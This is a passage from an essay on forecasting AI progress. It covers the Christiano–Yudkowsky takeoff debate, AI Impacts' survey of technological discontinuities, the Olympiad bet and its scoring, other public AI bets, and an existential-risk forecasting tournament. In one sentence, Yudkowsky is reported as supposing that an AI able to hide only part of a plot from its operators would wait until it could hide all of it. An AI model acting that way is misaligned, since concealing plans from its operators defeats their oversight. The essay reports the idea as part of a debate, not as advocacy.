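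He thought this reasoning had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts checked the doubling test against economic history by looking for times when output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. In one near miss, output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. This case didn't count because output had doubled during the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

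Christiano thought the best argument against his view was that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees despite having similar brains. He answered that evolution does not select animals for their ability to do science, so this ability could jump as a side effect of something else. AI developers work directly on making their systems useful, so he expected usefulness to rise more steadily.

### Smooth causes and abrupt effects

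Yudkowsky read the essay in September 2021 and wrote down his objections as he went. In the transcript of their chat, he and Christiano agree that powerful AI will have precursors. But Yudkowsky denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. He noted that the first nuclear reactor could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it succeeded, but was no use to anyone at that point. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% slower than their successful aeroplane. No one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

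He also thought an AI's behaviour could change abruptly while its abilities rose smoothly. An AI that can hide only 95% of a plot from its operators would be caught if it acted, so it has a reason to wait until it can hide all of it.

Yudkowsky expected little warning from the economy, because regulation and habit would keep weaker AI from having much effect. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time getting permission to sell it, so AI that designed one in an hour would hardly matter. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, without output ever doubling in four years. Christiano replied that AI could also improve factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips, and that at least one country would probably allow it.

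A later chat among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky narrowed the disagreement. They discussed how long an AI would need to improve itself, without human help, to the point of an intelligence explosion. Christiano guessed that this time would halve roughly every year as AI got better. An AI that needed two years would then appear about 13 years before one that needed two hours, because going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings. The slower AI would have finished long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that it would come more than two years earlier. If the gap is shorter than that, the faster AI reaches an intelligence explosion first.

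They returned to human evolution to decide which was more likely. Yudkowsky argued that if bigger brains were enough, elephants or dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, since a large animal can support a large brain more easily. He concluded that our ancestors must have had better mental machinery, which made extra brain tissue more valuable. He also inferred from human evolution that a fairly small change to an ape could produce an ability useful in almost every field, so AI developers might come across something similar. Christiano answered that chimpanzees were already extraordinarily clever for animals, and that primate brains had been growing at an accelerating rate for millions of years. He saw humans as the latest stage of a long trend. Cotra remarked that each man thought evolution and the history of technology supported his own view.

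### Which trend to extend

Yudkowsky also objected to how Christiano chose his evidence. He said that in the essay, Christiano treated smooth progress as normal and found a reason to exclude each exception from the reference class, but kept competitive manufacturing industries in it without argument. Christiano thought AI would develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and almost everything else, and that Yudkowsky was comparing it to nuclear weapons. He suspected that Yudkowsky felt equally sure that his own comparison was the natural one. This was reference class tennis again, although Yudkowsky also said plainly that he expected AGI to be different from earlier technologies.

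Trend extrapolation has a similar problem. "Trend lines permit anything," Yudkowsky wrote, because after any event someone can find a curve that passes through it. In their discussion of Go, the size of the jump depended heavily on the choice of measure. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo Zero was 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. At Christiano's rate that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took five, so AlphaGo Zero arrived 11 years early. After considering the extra hardware and other complications, Christiano settled on about ten years. Earlier in the same conversation, he had used a different measure and put the jump at five or six years.

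Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked the earlier measure in hindsight to make AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano answered that his graph of past progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He attributed the jump to how little anyone had spent on Go before DeepMind put a large team on it. He did not expect a company to make a similar jump in a field where its competitors had already invested heavily.

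Yudkowsky and Christiano even disagreed about whether Moravec's 1988 forecast had failed. Moravec wrote that a computer powerful enough for a humanlike mind would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Yudkowsky judged the forecast by the first date. Christiano and Cotra thought Moravec meant the second, which could still be about right.

Yudkowsky's point about hindsight is good, but it also applies to him. He often said AlphaGo had surprised people who thought like Christiano. Yet when superforecasters gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol, he did not disagree. Christiano objected that nobody can claim credit for a surprise without having predicted something different in advance. In a November chat with Christiano, Yudkowsky again judged a result after it appeared. He said EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari video games from about two hours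 of play, would falsify Christiano's view of modern AI if the report was true.

### AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps

AI Impacts had already collected evidence more systematically. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measures each in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a machine's performance has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600, and five years later a new model reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

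According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected around ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt, so the technologies they studied were not a random sample. They studied 38 trends in 21 areas. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, contained at least one jump of a century or more that clearly broke with the earlier pattern. Ten events caused these jumps.

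| Event | What jumped | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
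| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

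Yudkowsky could cite the list as evidence that century-sized jumps happen, sometimes for the reason he gave. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that the first aeroplane was already about as fast as an ocean liner. Planes got faster every year and their range grew gradually, but they couldn't affect the Atlantic speed record until one could fly the whole 1,600 miles. When that happened in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled at once.

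The *Great Eastern* also supports his complaint about trend lines. The ship was 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the sizes of British warships, which the researchers used for comparison, fit a hyperbola better, and on that curve it was only 11 to 13 years early.

Christiano could point out that large jumps were rare even among trends chosen because they seemed likely to contain them, and that several mattered little at the time. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed within weeks. Even nuclear weapons did not clearly give more explosive power per dollar at first. AI Impacts also found no jump of more than ten years' progress in computer chess between 1984 and 2018, or from AlexNet, the 2012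 program that started the boom in neural networks, though it had only two years of earlier data to compare AlexNet with.

AI Impacts called its 32% a loose upper bound for technology in general. Another count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposed that a stricter review might confirm a third of these, or 8% of the 50.

Turning such figures into a forecast for AI is hard. AI Impacts found about one large, clear jump per trend per thousand years. At that rate, a single measure of AI has about a 2% chance of such a jump in 20 years, but someone watching 100 measures should expect about two. The study's threshold is also too high for this dispute. An AI that made five years of progress in a day could end up in control of the world, but AI Impacts would not have recorded it, because it counted only jumps of at least ten years'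 progress.

### Why they could not find a bet

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything measurable, including test scores, the price of computing power, wages and the income from AI coding tools. Yudkowsky kept declining. He expected most trends to continue for the next few years, as any superforecaster would. He thought some would suddenly break upwards, but he didn't know which. He considered betting on a collection of trends, but doubted Christiano would offer attractive odds, since Christiano also expected a few surprises.

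Yudkowsky and Christiano considered betting on whether the world economy would grow by 10% in one year before an AI catastrophe. Christiano could collect as soon as that growth occurred, but Yudkowsky could not collect on his most distinctive prediction, because he would win only when the world ended.

Christiano found it odd that a deep truth about AGI would have no visible consequences until the last moment. He also argued that if he and Yudkowsky agreed about everything that could be checked beforehand, neither could claim the better record. Cotra added that Yudkowsky expected powerful AI sooner than Christiano did, so they ought to disagree about something before 2030. These objections seem right. They show the drawback of a weak inside view, though not that Yudkowsky was wrong about the end. A forecaster who avoids dates and numbers can rarely lose a bet, so they can rarely earn much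 trust by winning one.

Christiano said his main update from the first conversation was that regulation played a much larger part in Yudkowsky's view than he had realised. Yudkowsky didn't expect an unknown company to suddenly earn a fortune from AI, even though he thought one might suddenly end the world.

Christiano did make one risky forecast without a bet. He thought the chipmaker Nvidia would do worse than other companies exposed to AI, because it would not be able to keep selling its chips for about ten times what they cost to make. Demand for those chips made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world. Yudkowsky had offered no forecast of his own, so he gained nothing from the mistake.

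### The terms of the Olympiad bet

In September, Christiano had offered to predict how long AI would take to get from the level of an average high-school student to a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best young mathematicians. In November, a LessWrong reader suggested betting on a gold medal and mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus showed about an 8% chance of AI winning one by 2025. Yudkowsky doubled that to at least 16%.

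Christiano first said 4%. He went through the problems from the previous ten Olympiads, imagining what a very good theorem-proving program could do with each. He decided that gold would have been unlikely in four of the years, tough but possible in another four, and imaginable in the remaining two. He had also underestimated how often a contestant could win gold by solving only four of the six problems. He raised his estimate to 8%.

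The two men had partly swapped methods. Christiano defended trend extrapolation but had no trend to extend, so he worked from the details of the problems. Yudkowsky started from a crowd's forecast and adjusted it, even though he distrusted deference.

In early 2022, Christiano wrote down the final terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet covered the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and no money was at stake.

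| Prediction | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest can win gold under its time limits | 8% | 16% |
| An AI built before the contest can solve the hardest problem | 4% | No estimate |

Under Christiano's rule, problem 6, the last one, would normally count as the hardest. Problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was about geometry, or if problem 3 was about combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was about algebra. He wanted to exclude problems that look hard to people but that a computer can solve mechanically.

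Some readers thought both men were too pessimistic, and one gave a 30% chance of gold. Christiano thought most people working in deep learning would put the chance above 16%, and said this made him uneasy.

### The results of 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. They needed up to three days for some problems, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

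The systems had solved problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so Christiano's rule counted problem 3 as the hardest, and neither system solved it. The rule worked as he had designed it, although anyone reading the news would have thought that AI had solved the hardest problem.

A year later, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI both reached gold. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that they solved the same five problems, just enough for a gold medal. Neither solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem that counted as the hardest under the bet's rule.

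Yudkowsky therefore came out ahead on gold, but the event Christiano had given 4% did not happen. The deadline had caused some confusion because Yudkowsky originally spoke of AI having the ability by the end of 2025. Christiano had explained in the prediction market on the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he meant an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the result.

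### Scoring the forecasts

Christiano proposed to score the bet in bits. The better forecaster receives the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities for what actually happened:

- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gets log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit.
- If no AI wins gold, Christiano gets log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

One bit of evidence doubles the weight a reader gives one forecaster relative to the other. A reader who had trusted Christiano four times as much as Yudkowsky would now trust him twice as much. A failure would have raised Christiano's relative weight by only about 10%, because both men already expected one.

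The scoring is lopsided but fair, since each man could expect a small gain by his own probabilities. Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, and Christiano's was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits.

The score compares only these two forecasters. Both thought gold was unlikely, and the reader who said 30% beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits, almost the same margin by which Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Their forecasts on the hardest problem couldn't be scored because Yudkowsky had not given a number. If he had said 8%, Christiano would have gained 0.06 bits.

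One reader thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much for a question that neither man had studied closely, and suggested multiplying it by about 1.05 instead. Christiano kept the formula but largely agreed, saying it would be reasonable not to update much in either direction.

### Takeoff after the gold medals

Before the result, Christiano had also written down how a gold medal would change his forecasts. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a hard takeoff, the abrupt kind Yudkowsky expected, from 30% to about 50%. If engineers could win gold so soon, progress might depend more on when people made a serious effort than on a slow, steady increase in computing power.

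He also listed limits to what the bet could test. Machine theorem proving had hardly any trend to extend. Few people had worked on it, so a jump there would be weak evidence about crowded fields. It also had little economic value, so the bet could not show whether companies would invest heavily in AI before a takeoff.

The way AI won gold weakens the case for the larger change in his views on takeoff. AI reached silver a year before gold, and then two rich companies reached the same score in the same month. A hard takeoff would look more like one little-known project suddenly getting far ahead of the others. Epoch AI also points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. The contest that year had almost no problems of intermediate difficulty, so it was a poor measure of recent progress.

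The result, a medal earlier than Christiano expected, counts against slow timelines much more than against a smooth takeoff. One commenter on the bet said that people had come to conflate the two because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

The step from silver to gold within a year fits one of the few general predictions Yudkowsky made in 2021, that AI would take less and less time to go from first competence at a task to surpassing the best humans. In chess and Go, getting from strong amateur play to the top had taken decades. But Christiano replied at the time that he also expected such transitions to take years rather than decades, so the speed of progress in mathematics is little evidence for one view over the other.

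They had named a few other signs to watch for. Yudkowsky said that if spending on a single AGI project passed $50 billion, observers should start to suspect they were in Christiano's world. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres. Christiano said he would suspect he was in Yudkowsky's world if AI looked very smart but added little economic value. AI companies now earn tens of billions of dollars a year, which is evidence against Yudkowsky's world, but world output is still growing at about the same rate as before and has not yet doubled in four years, let alone in one.

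## Other public bets on AI progress

Besides the Olympiad bet, people have made many public bets since 2017 on AI exam results, image generators, research papers, economic growth and the end of the world. Some bettors who expected faster progress extended trends rather than reasoning from the inside view, while some of their opponents relied on a causal account of what AI lacked.

### Barnett on both sides

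In April 2022 a LessWrong post gave more than a 30% chance that AI would be extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The AI forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was overstated. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven milestones and offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of them. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, or 3:1 odds in their favour for 1 January 2030.

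| Milestone | Barnett's view of it later in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test | The trend pointed to 90% within a few years |
| A single training run using 10³⁰ FLOP or $1 billion of hardware | Computation was doubling every six months, which was fast enough |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
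| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a coding test, with one try at each | Wrong programs could pass the test |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that washes dishes and puts them away reliably at about human speed | Probably still a good bet |
| Tesla's self-driving software makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

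Tomás B. accepted the bet with the 2026 deadline, staking $500 against Barnett's $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger accepted the one with the 2030 deadline, staking $1,500 against Barnett's $500. Barnett thought he would probably lose the second bet, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average.

He had not used a base rate or a causal model, or checked the trends. For MATH, he had relied on statements by the test's creators and others that it was difficult. When a new model did unexpectedly well, he downloaded the problems and found many of them simple. The previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old model. In a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he wrote that past trends already implied a loss unless progress slowed a lot.

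Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. AI later passed the mathematics milestones before 2026, but not the ones for dishes and driving. One reader thought Barnett should accept the timelines he had bet against. Barnett replied that his median date for AI that does very well on college exams, which was mostly what the bet tested, had moved from about 2030 to 2025, while his date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

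By then Barnett had also bet on faster progress. The economist Bryan Caplan had given ChatGPT his labour economics midterm, and it got a D. In January 2023 Barnett, who studied AI trends for a living, bet Caplan $500 that an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029. Caplan argued from a reference class, and in *AI Bet!* he put the base rate of new technologies "grossly overpromising and underdelivering" at 95% or more.

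GPT-4 came out in March and scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, where an A started at 60. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked a set of its answers himself and also gave it an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He had expected a C that year and a B three years later. He still did not concede, because he gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck.

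His base rate may be the wrong one for this bet even if it is accurate. A technology can get top marks on economics exams and still disappoint its investors, so a record of disappointing technologies is weak evidence about exam grades. One reader pointed out that a forecaster who always applies such a rate will be right 95% of the time but miss every technology that matters.

### Two theories about missing abilities

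In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw a fox, an astronaut and lipstick, but put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt asked for it on the fox. Scott Alexander expected a few months of further research to fix such mistakes. A commenter, Vitor, thought the mistakes showed that the system had no internal model of the world, and that fixing them might be as hard as building human-level AI. Vitor also mentioned that an earlier prediction by Alexander about the size of language models had not come true.

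They bet $100. On 1 June 2025 the best available image model would produce ten images for each of five prompts:

- a stained glass image of a woman in a library, where a raven perched on her shoulder holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D picture of an astronaut holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
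- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win if three of the five prompts each produced at least one image that was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), saying that Google's Imagen had produced the cat, the llama and the basketball. He took this as some evidence that scaling and normal progress were enough. Readers objected, so Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his staff grade the pictures. They accepted only the cat, because the best bell looked more like a globe and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

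Even with prompts this specific, the score depended on the grader. In 2025, Alexander retrospectively gave Imagen 3's pictures from December 2024 three out of five, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong post, gave the model four. But Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that ChatGPT 4o got all five right on its first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

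Alexander's expectation of steady progress had predicted the result better than a causal account of what the models lacked. If the problem was as hard as human-level AI, ChatGPT 4o should not have solved it. A weaker version of the account could still be true, because the bet did not restrict how developers built the winning model. A critic commenting on Astral Codex Ten said their 2022 claim had been about the limits of scaling up training data alone. 4o also failed a harder prompt that combined the fox, the raven and the basketball with a newspaper headline, so a slightly stricter bet would have gone the other way.

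Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, reasoned much as Vitor had and lost a bet to Besiroglu, who now took the side of faster progress. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms, agreed in March 2025. Besiroglu would win if, by March 2030, an AI working autonomously could write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, using at most $100,000 of computation per paper. Litt would be the judge. He staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250, so the bet made sense for him only if he was more than 75% sure that AI would fall short.

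Litt argued that the models had to be missing some abilities, because they knew far more mathematics than any person but weren't doing the excellent research that a person with that knowledge would do. By February 2026 he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), and he conceded in August, days after OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, he says that AI acquired some of the missing abilities much more easily than he expected and didn't need others, because its superhuman strengths made up for them. Forecasts based on what a system lacks are generally open to this error, since the forecaster may correctly identify a missing ability and still be wrong that the task requires it.

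Litt conceded before anyone had met the exact condition. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had said he would recommend an AI proof to the *Annals* without hesitation. That proof was about distances between points, not number theory. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a central problem in number theory. The proof is more than good enough for the journal, but it is still unclear whether the models worked as independently as the bet required.

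### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. Both promised to donate the same amounts even if they won, so the bet only decides who picks the charity.

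Marcus took the tasks from tests he had proposed in earlier essays. Neither man gave a base rate or a trend in the announcement. It attributes the odds to Brundage's strong confidence and cautions readers against inferring Marcus's beliefs from them. At those odds, Brundage could expect to profit only if his chance of winning was above about 91% (20,000 ÷ 22,000). Early forecasts on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%.

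The judges have not ruled on any task, so the assessments below are estimates.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Probably close |
| Answer questions about the plot and characters of a new novel, including what is only implied | Probably met |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Probably met, if the AI can check sources |
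| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Uncertain |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably met, if the AI can check citations |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Uncertain, because of "reliably" and "bug-free" |
| Write Pulitzer-level fiction and non-fiction with little or no human help | No sign of it |
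| Write Oscar-level screenplays with little or no human help | No sign of it |
| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Arguably met in mathematics |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Very probably met |

The Riemann proof is relevant to three of the tasks. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the people who maintain Lean and its library confirmed it. The proof goes far beyond the proof-conversion task, which Marcus and Brundage later eased to 20 papers that build on mathematics already in such libraries. It is also a strong candidate for a Nobel-level discovery, if the judges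 count mathematics as science and think Alpöge's part was small enough. It is weaker evidence about bug-free code, because Lean automatically rejects invalid proofs and most ordinary software has no such check.

In a study of 14,419 self-published ebooks, titles with more than 25% AI text rose from almost none of the observed sales to roughly 20% by the second quarter of 2026 (MINT Research, 2026). One such title earned $643,000. Readers will buy such books, but a Pulitzer jury applies a different standard.

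If the books and screenplays fail, Brundage has to succeed on all eight of the others. Even if each were 90% likely and independent, he would have only a 43% chance (0.9⁸). AI abilities tend to improve together, so his true chance would be higher, but it is unlikely to reach 91%. Marcus could therefore win even if, by 2027, AI has done things that few people expected.

### Why the optimist pays first

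*Betting on bad futures* explains a way to bet on the end of the world that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. Since nobody could collect after the world ended, the optimist pays the pessimist immediately, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world survives.

In January 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI outside human control would end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if it has not. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" (Caplan 2017).

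The odds look even, but Caplan has to wait 13 years for his money. If p is the chance of doom and r is the yearly interest rate after inflation, the bet is fair when

200 × (1 − p) = 100 × (1 + r)¹³

| Interest rate after inflation | Chance of doom at which the bet is fair |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

At a real interest rate of 5.5%, Caplan could double his money without betting, so he described the deal as mainly a bet that real rates would stay below that. The economist Scott Sumner commented that it was really a loan, since mortgages wouldn't have to be repaid after the end of the world either. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate would do better to take that loan than to bet with Caplan. Interest rates may also reflect investors' expectations about AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that rates would be high if investors expected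 transformative AI soon, whether they expected it to go well or badly, and that long-term rates were low.

Yudkowsky's side of the bet with Caplan was partly a joke. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump becoming president, after siding with the superforecasters on both. Caplan had won all of his bets, so Yudkowsky wanted to use Caplan's luck to help the world survive. He said the bet did not necessarily reflect a firm view, so it is a poor test of his causal model of AI.

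In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan describes a similar bet he later made with Greg Colbourn. Colbourn also made one for €10,000 that runs to the end of 2027. Readers of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* argued over whether Colbourn would do better with an ordinary loan. The reply was that he could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest.

### Bets on the economy

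*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet in which Caplan pays Holden Karnofsky $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Karnofsky pays Caplan $1,000. Quadrupling in 20 years requires growth of about 7.2% a year, more than double the recent rate. Karnofsky said he believed his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period, a base rate of zero, but he expected something unprecedented. Caplan expected AI to spread slowly, as electricity and the internet had.

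Of these bets, this one most clearly sets a reference class against the belief that AI is an exception. But Karnofsky needs only a 17% chance of winning for the bet to be worthwhile, so he could take it without thinking such growth or collapse was likely.

In February 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" on 14 February 2029. According to Kling's *AI and the Economy*, deBoer chose economic measures because he thought people could keep redefining terms such as AGI. His limits were wide, allowing unemployment to rise to 18%, for example, and output to fall by 30% or grow by 35%. But every condition had to hold for him to win, including that no single occupation in the official statistics would lose half its jobs. In *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen agreed with deBoer on everything except that condition, because some of the occupations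 are very small.

Early traders in Manifold's market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave deBoer a 61% chance of being right on every condition. Ten independent conditions that each had a 95% chance of holding would all hold with about the same probability (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%), so the price doesn't mean that traders expected an economic upheaval.

In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt, the sceptic, staked $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus (not Gary Marcus) on a crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt wins if at least two of three conditions are met: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, and Nvidia's data centre business takes in less than $8.5 billion in a quarter. Remmelt is about to lose, because with less than a month left, all three companies are earning far more than these amounts.

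### Who bets, and which bets settle early

Very few people took Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, although many LessWrong readers said they expected AGI soon. One reader suspected that the others believed this less firmly than they claimed. Barnett thought most people had not noticed how easy the milestones were. People also had financial reasons to decline, so a refusal to bet is weak evidence about what a person believes. The 2030 bet tied up $1,500 for almost eight years to win $500, a return of under 4% a year. Someone who expects AI to upend the world by then also has little use for the winnings.

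An unbroken record of wins can also be misleading. One reader of the 2017 announcement said Caplan's skill was finding people willing to make bad bets. Another pointed out that anyone could build a perfect record by betting ten economists that the dollar won't collapse.

Barnett chose test scores because people who expected a sudden takeoff and people who expected a gradual one could both accept them as signs of progress. For the same reason, the result could not show which group was right. It was also limited evidence about timelines. If Barnett gave a 55% chance to losing the 2030 bet and Helm-Burger gave 90%, the loss should raise Helm-Burger's credibility relative to Barnett's by a factor of about 1.6 (0.90 ÷ 0.55).

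Those who expected faster progress won the bets with Vitor, Litt, Barnett and Besiroglu, but counting only settled bets makes their record look better than it is. A bet that AI will do something by 2030 can end early if AI does it, or clearly soon will, whereas the sceptic usually has to wait for the deadline to win. Caplan, for example, can't win his bet with Yudkowsky before 2030 or his bet with Karnofsky before the end of 2044.

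## Superforecasters and AI specialists in forecasting tournaments

A list of settled bets is poor evidence about which kinds of forecaster do well, because bettors choose their own questions and opponents. In a tournament, everyone answers the same questions. In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute began a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists predicted threats to humanity over the rest of the century.

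### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were specialists in various threats or general researchers on existential risk, and about 30 of them counted as AI experts. Over four months they forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally with access to another team's written arguments. The institute offered prizes for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

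Nobody can wait until 2100 to pay the best forecaster. For dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and earned more the closer they came. In a post on the AI results, the Forecasting Research Institute gives these median forecasts:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
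| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The specialists thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though they were offered money to persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that supported their existing views because a forecast for 2100 was unlikely ever to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone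 else was.

Participants gave more mundane explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning by the time they came. Another said the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions.

People who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI specialists, the top fifth at this task had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, although that was only five people. Superforecasters did better than specialists at the task, but only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small group who often discuss forecasts together, so their scores may reflect familiarity with one another more than insight into risks through 2100.

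The specialists were not a random sample. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. The wording of the questions may also have affected the forecasts. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. Nobody tested whether superforecasters or specialists would shift similarly.

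### Base rates and causal models in the rationales

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. The summaries give the reasons for high and low forecasts but rarely identify who made each point.

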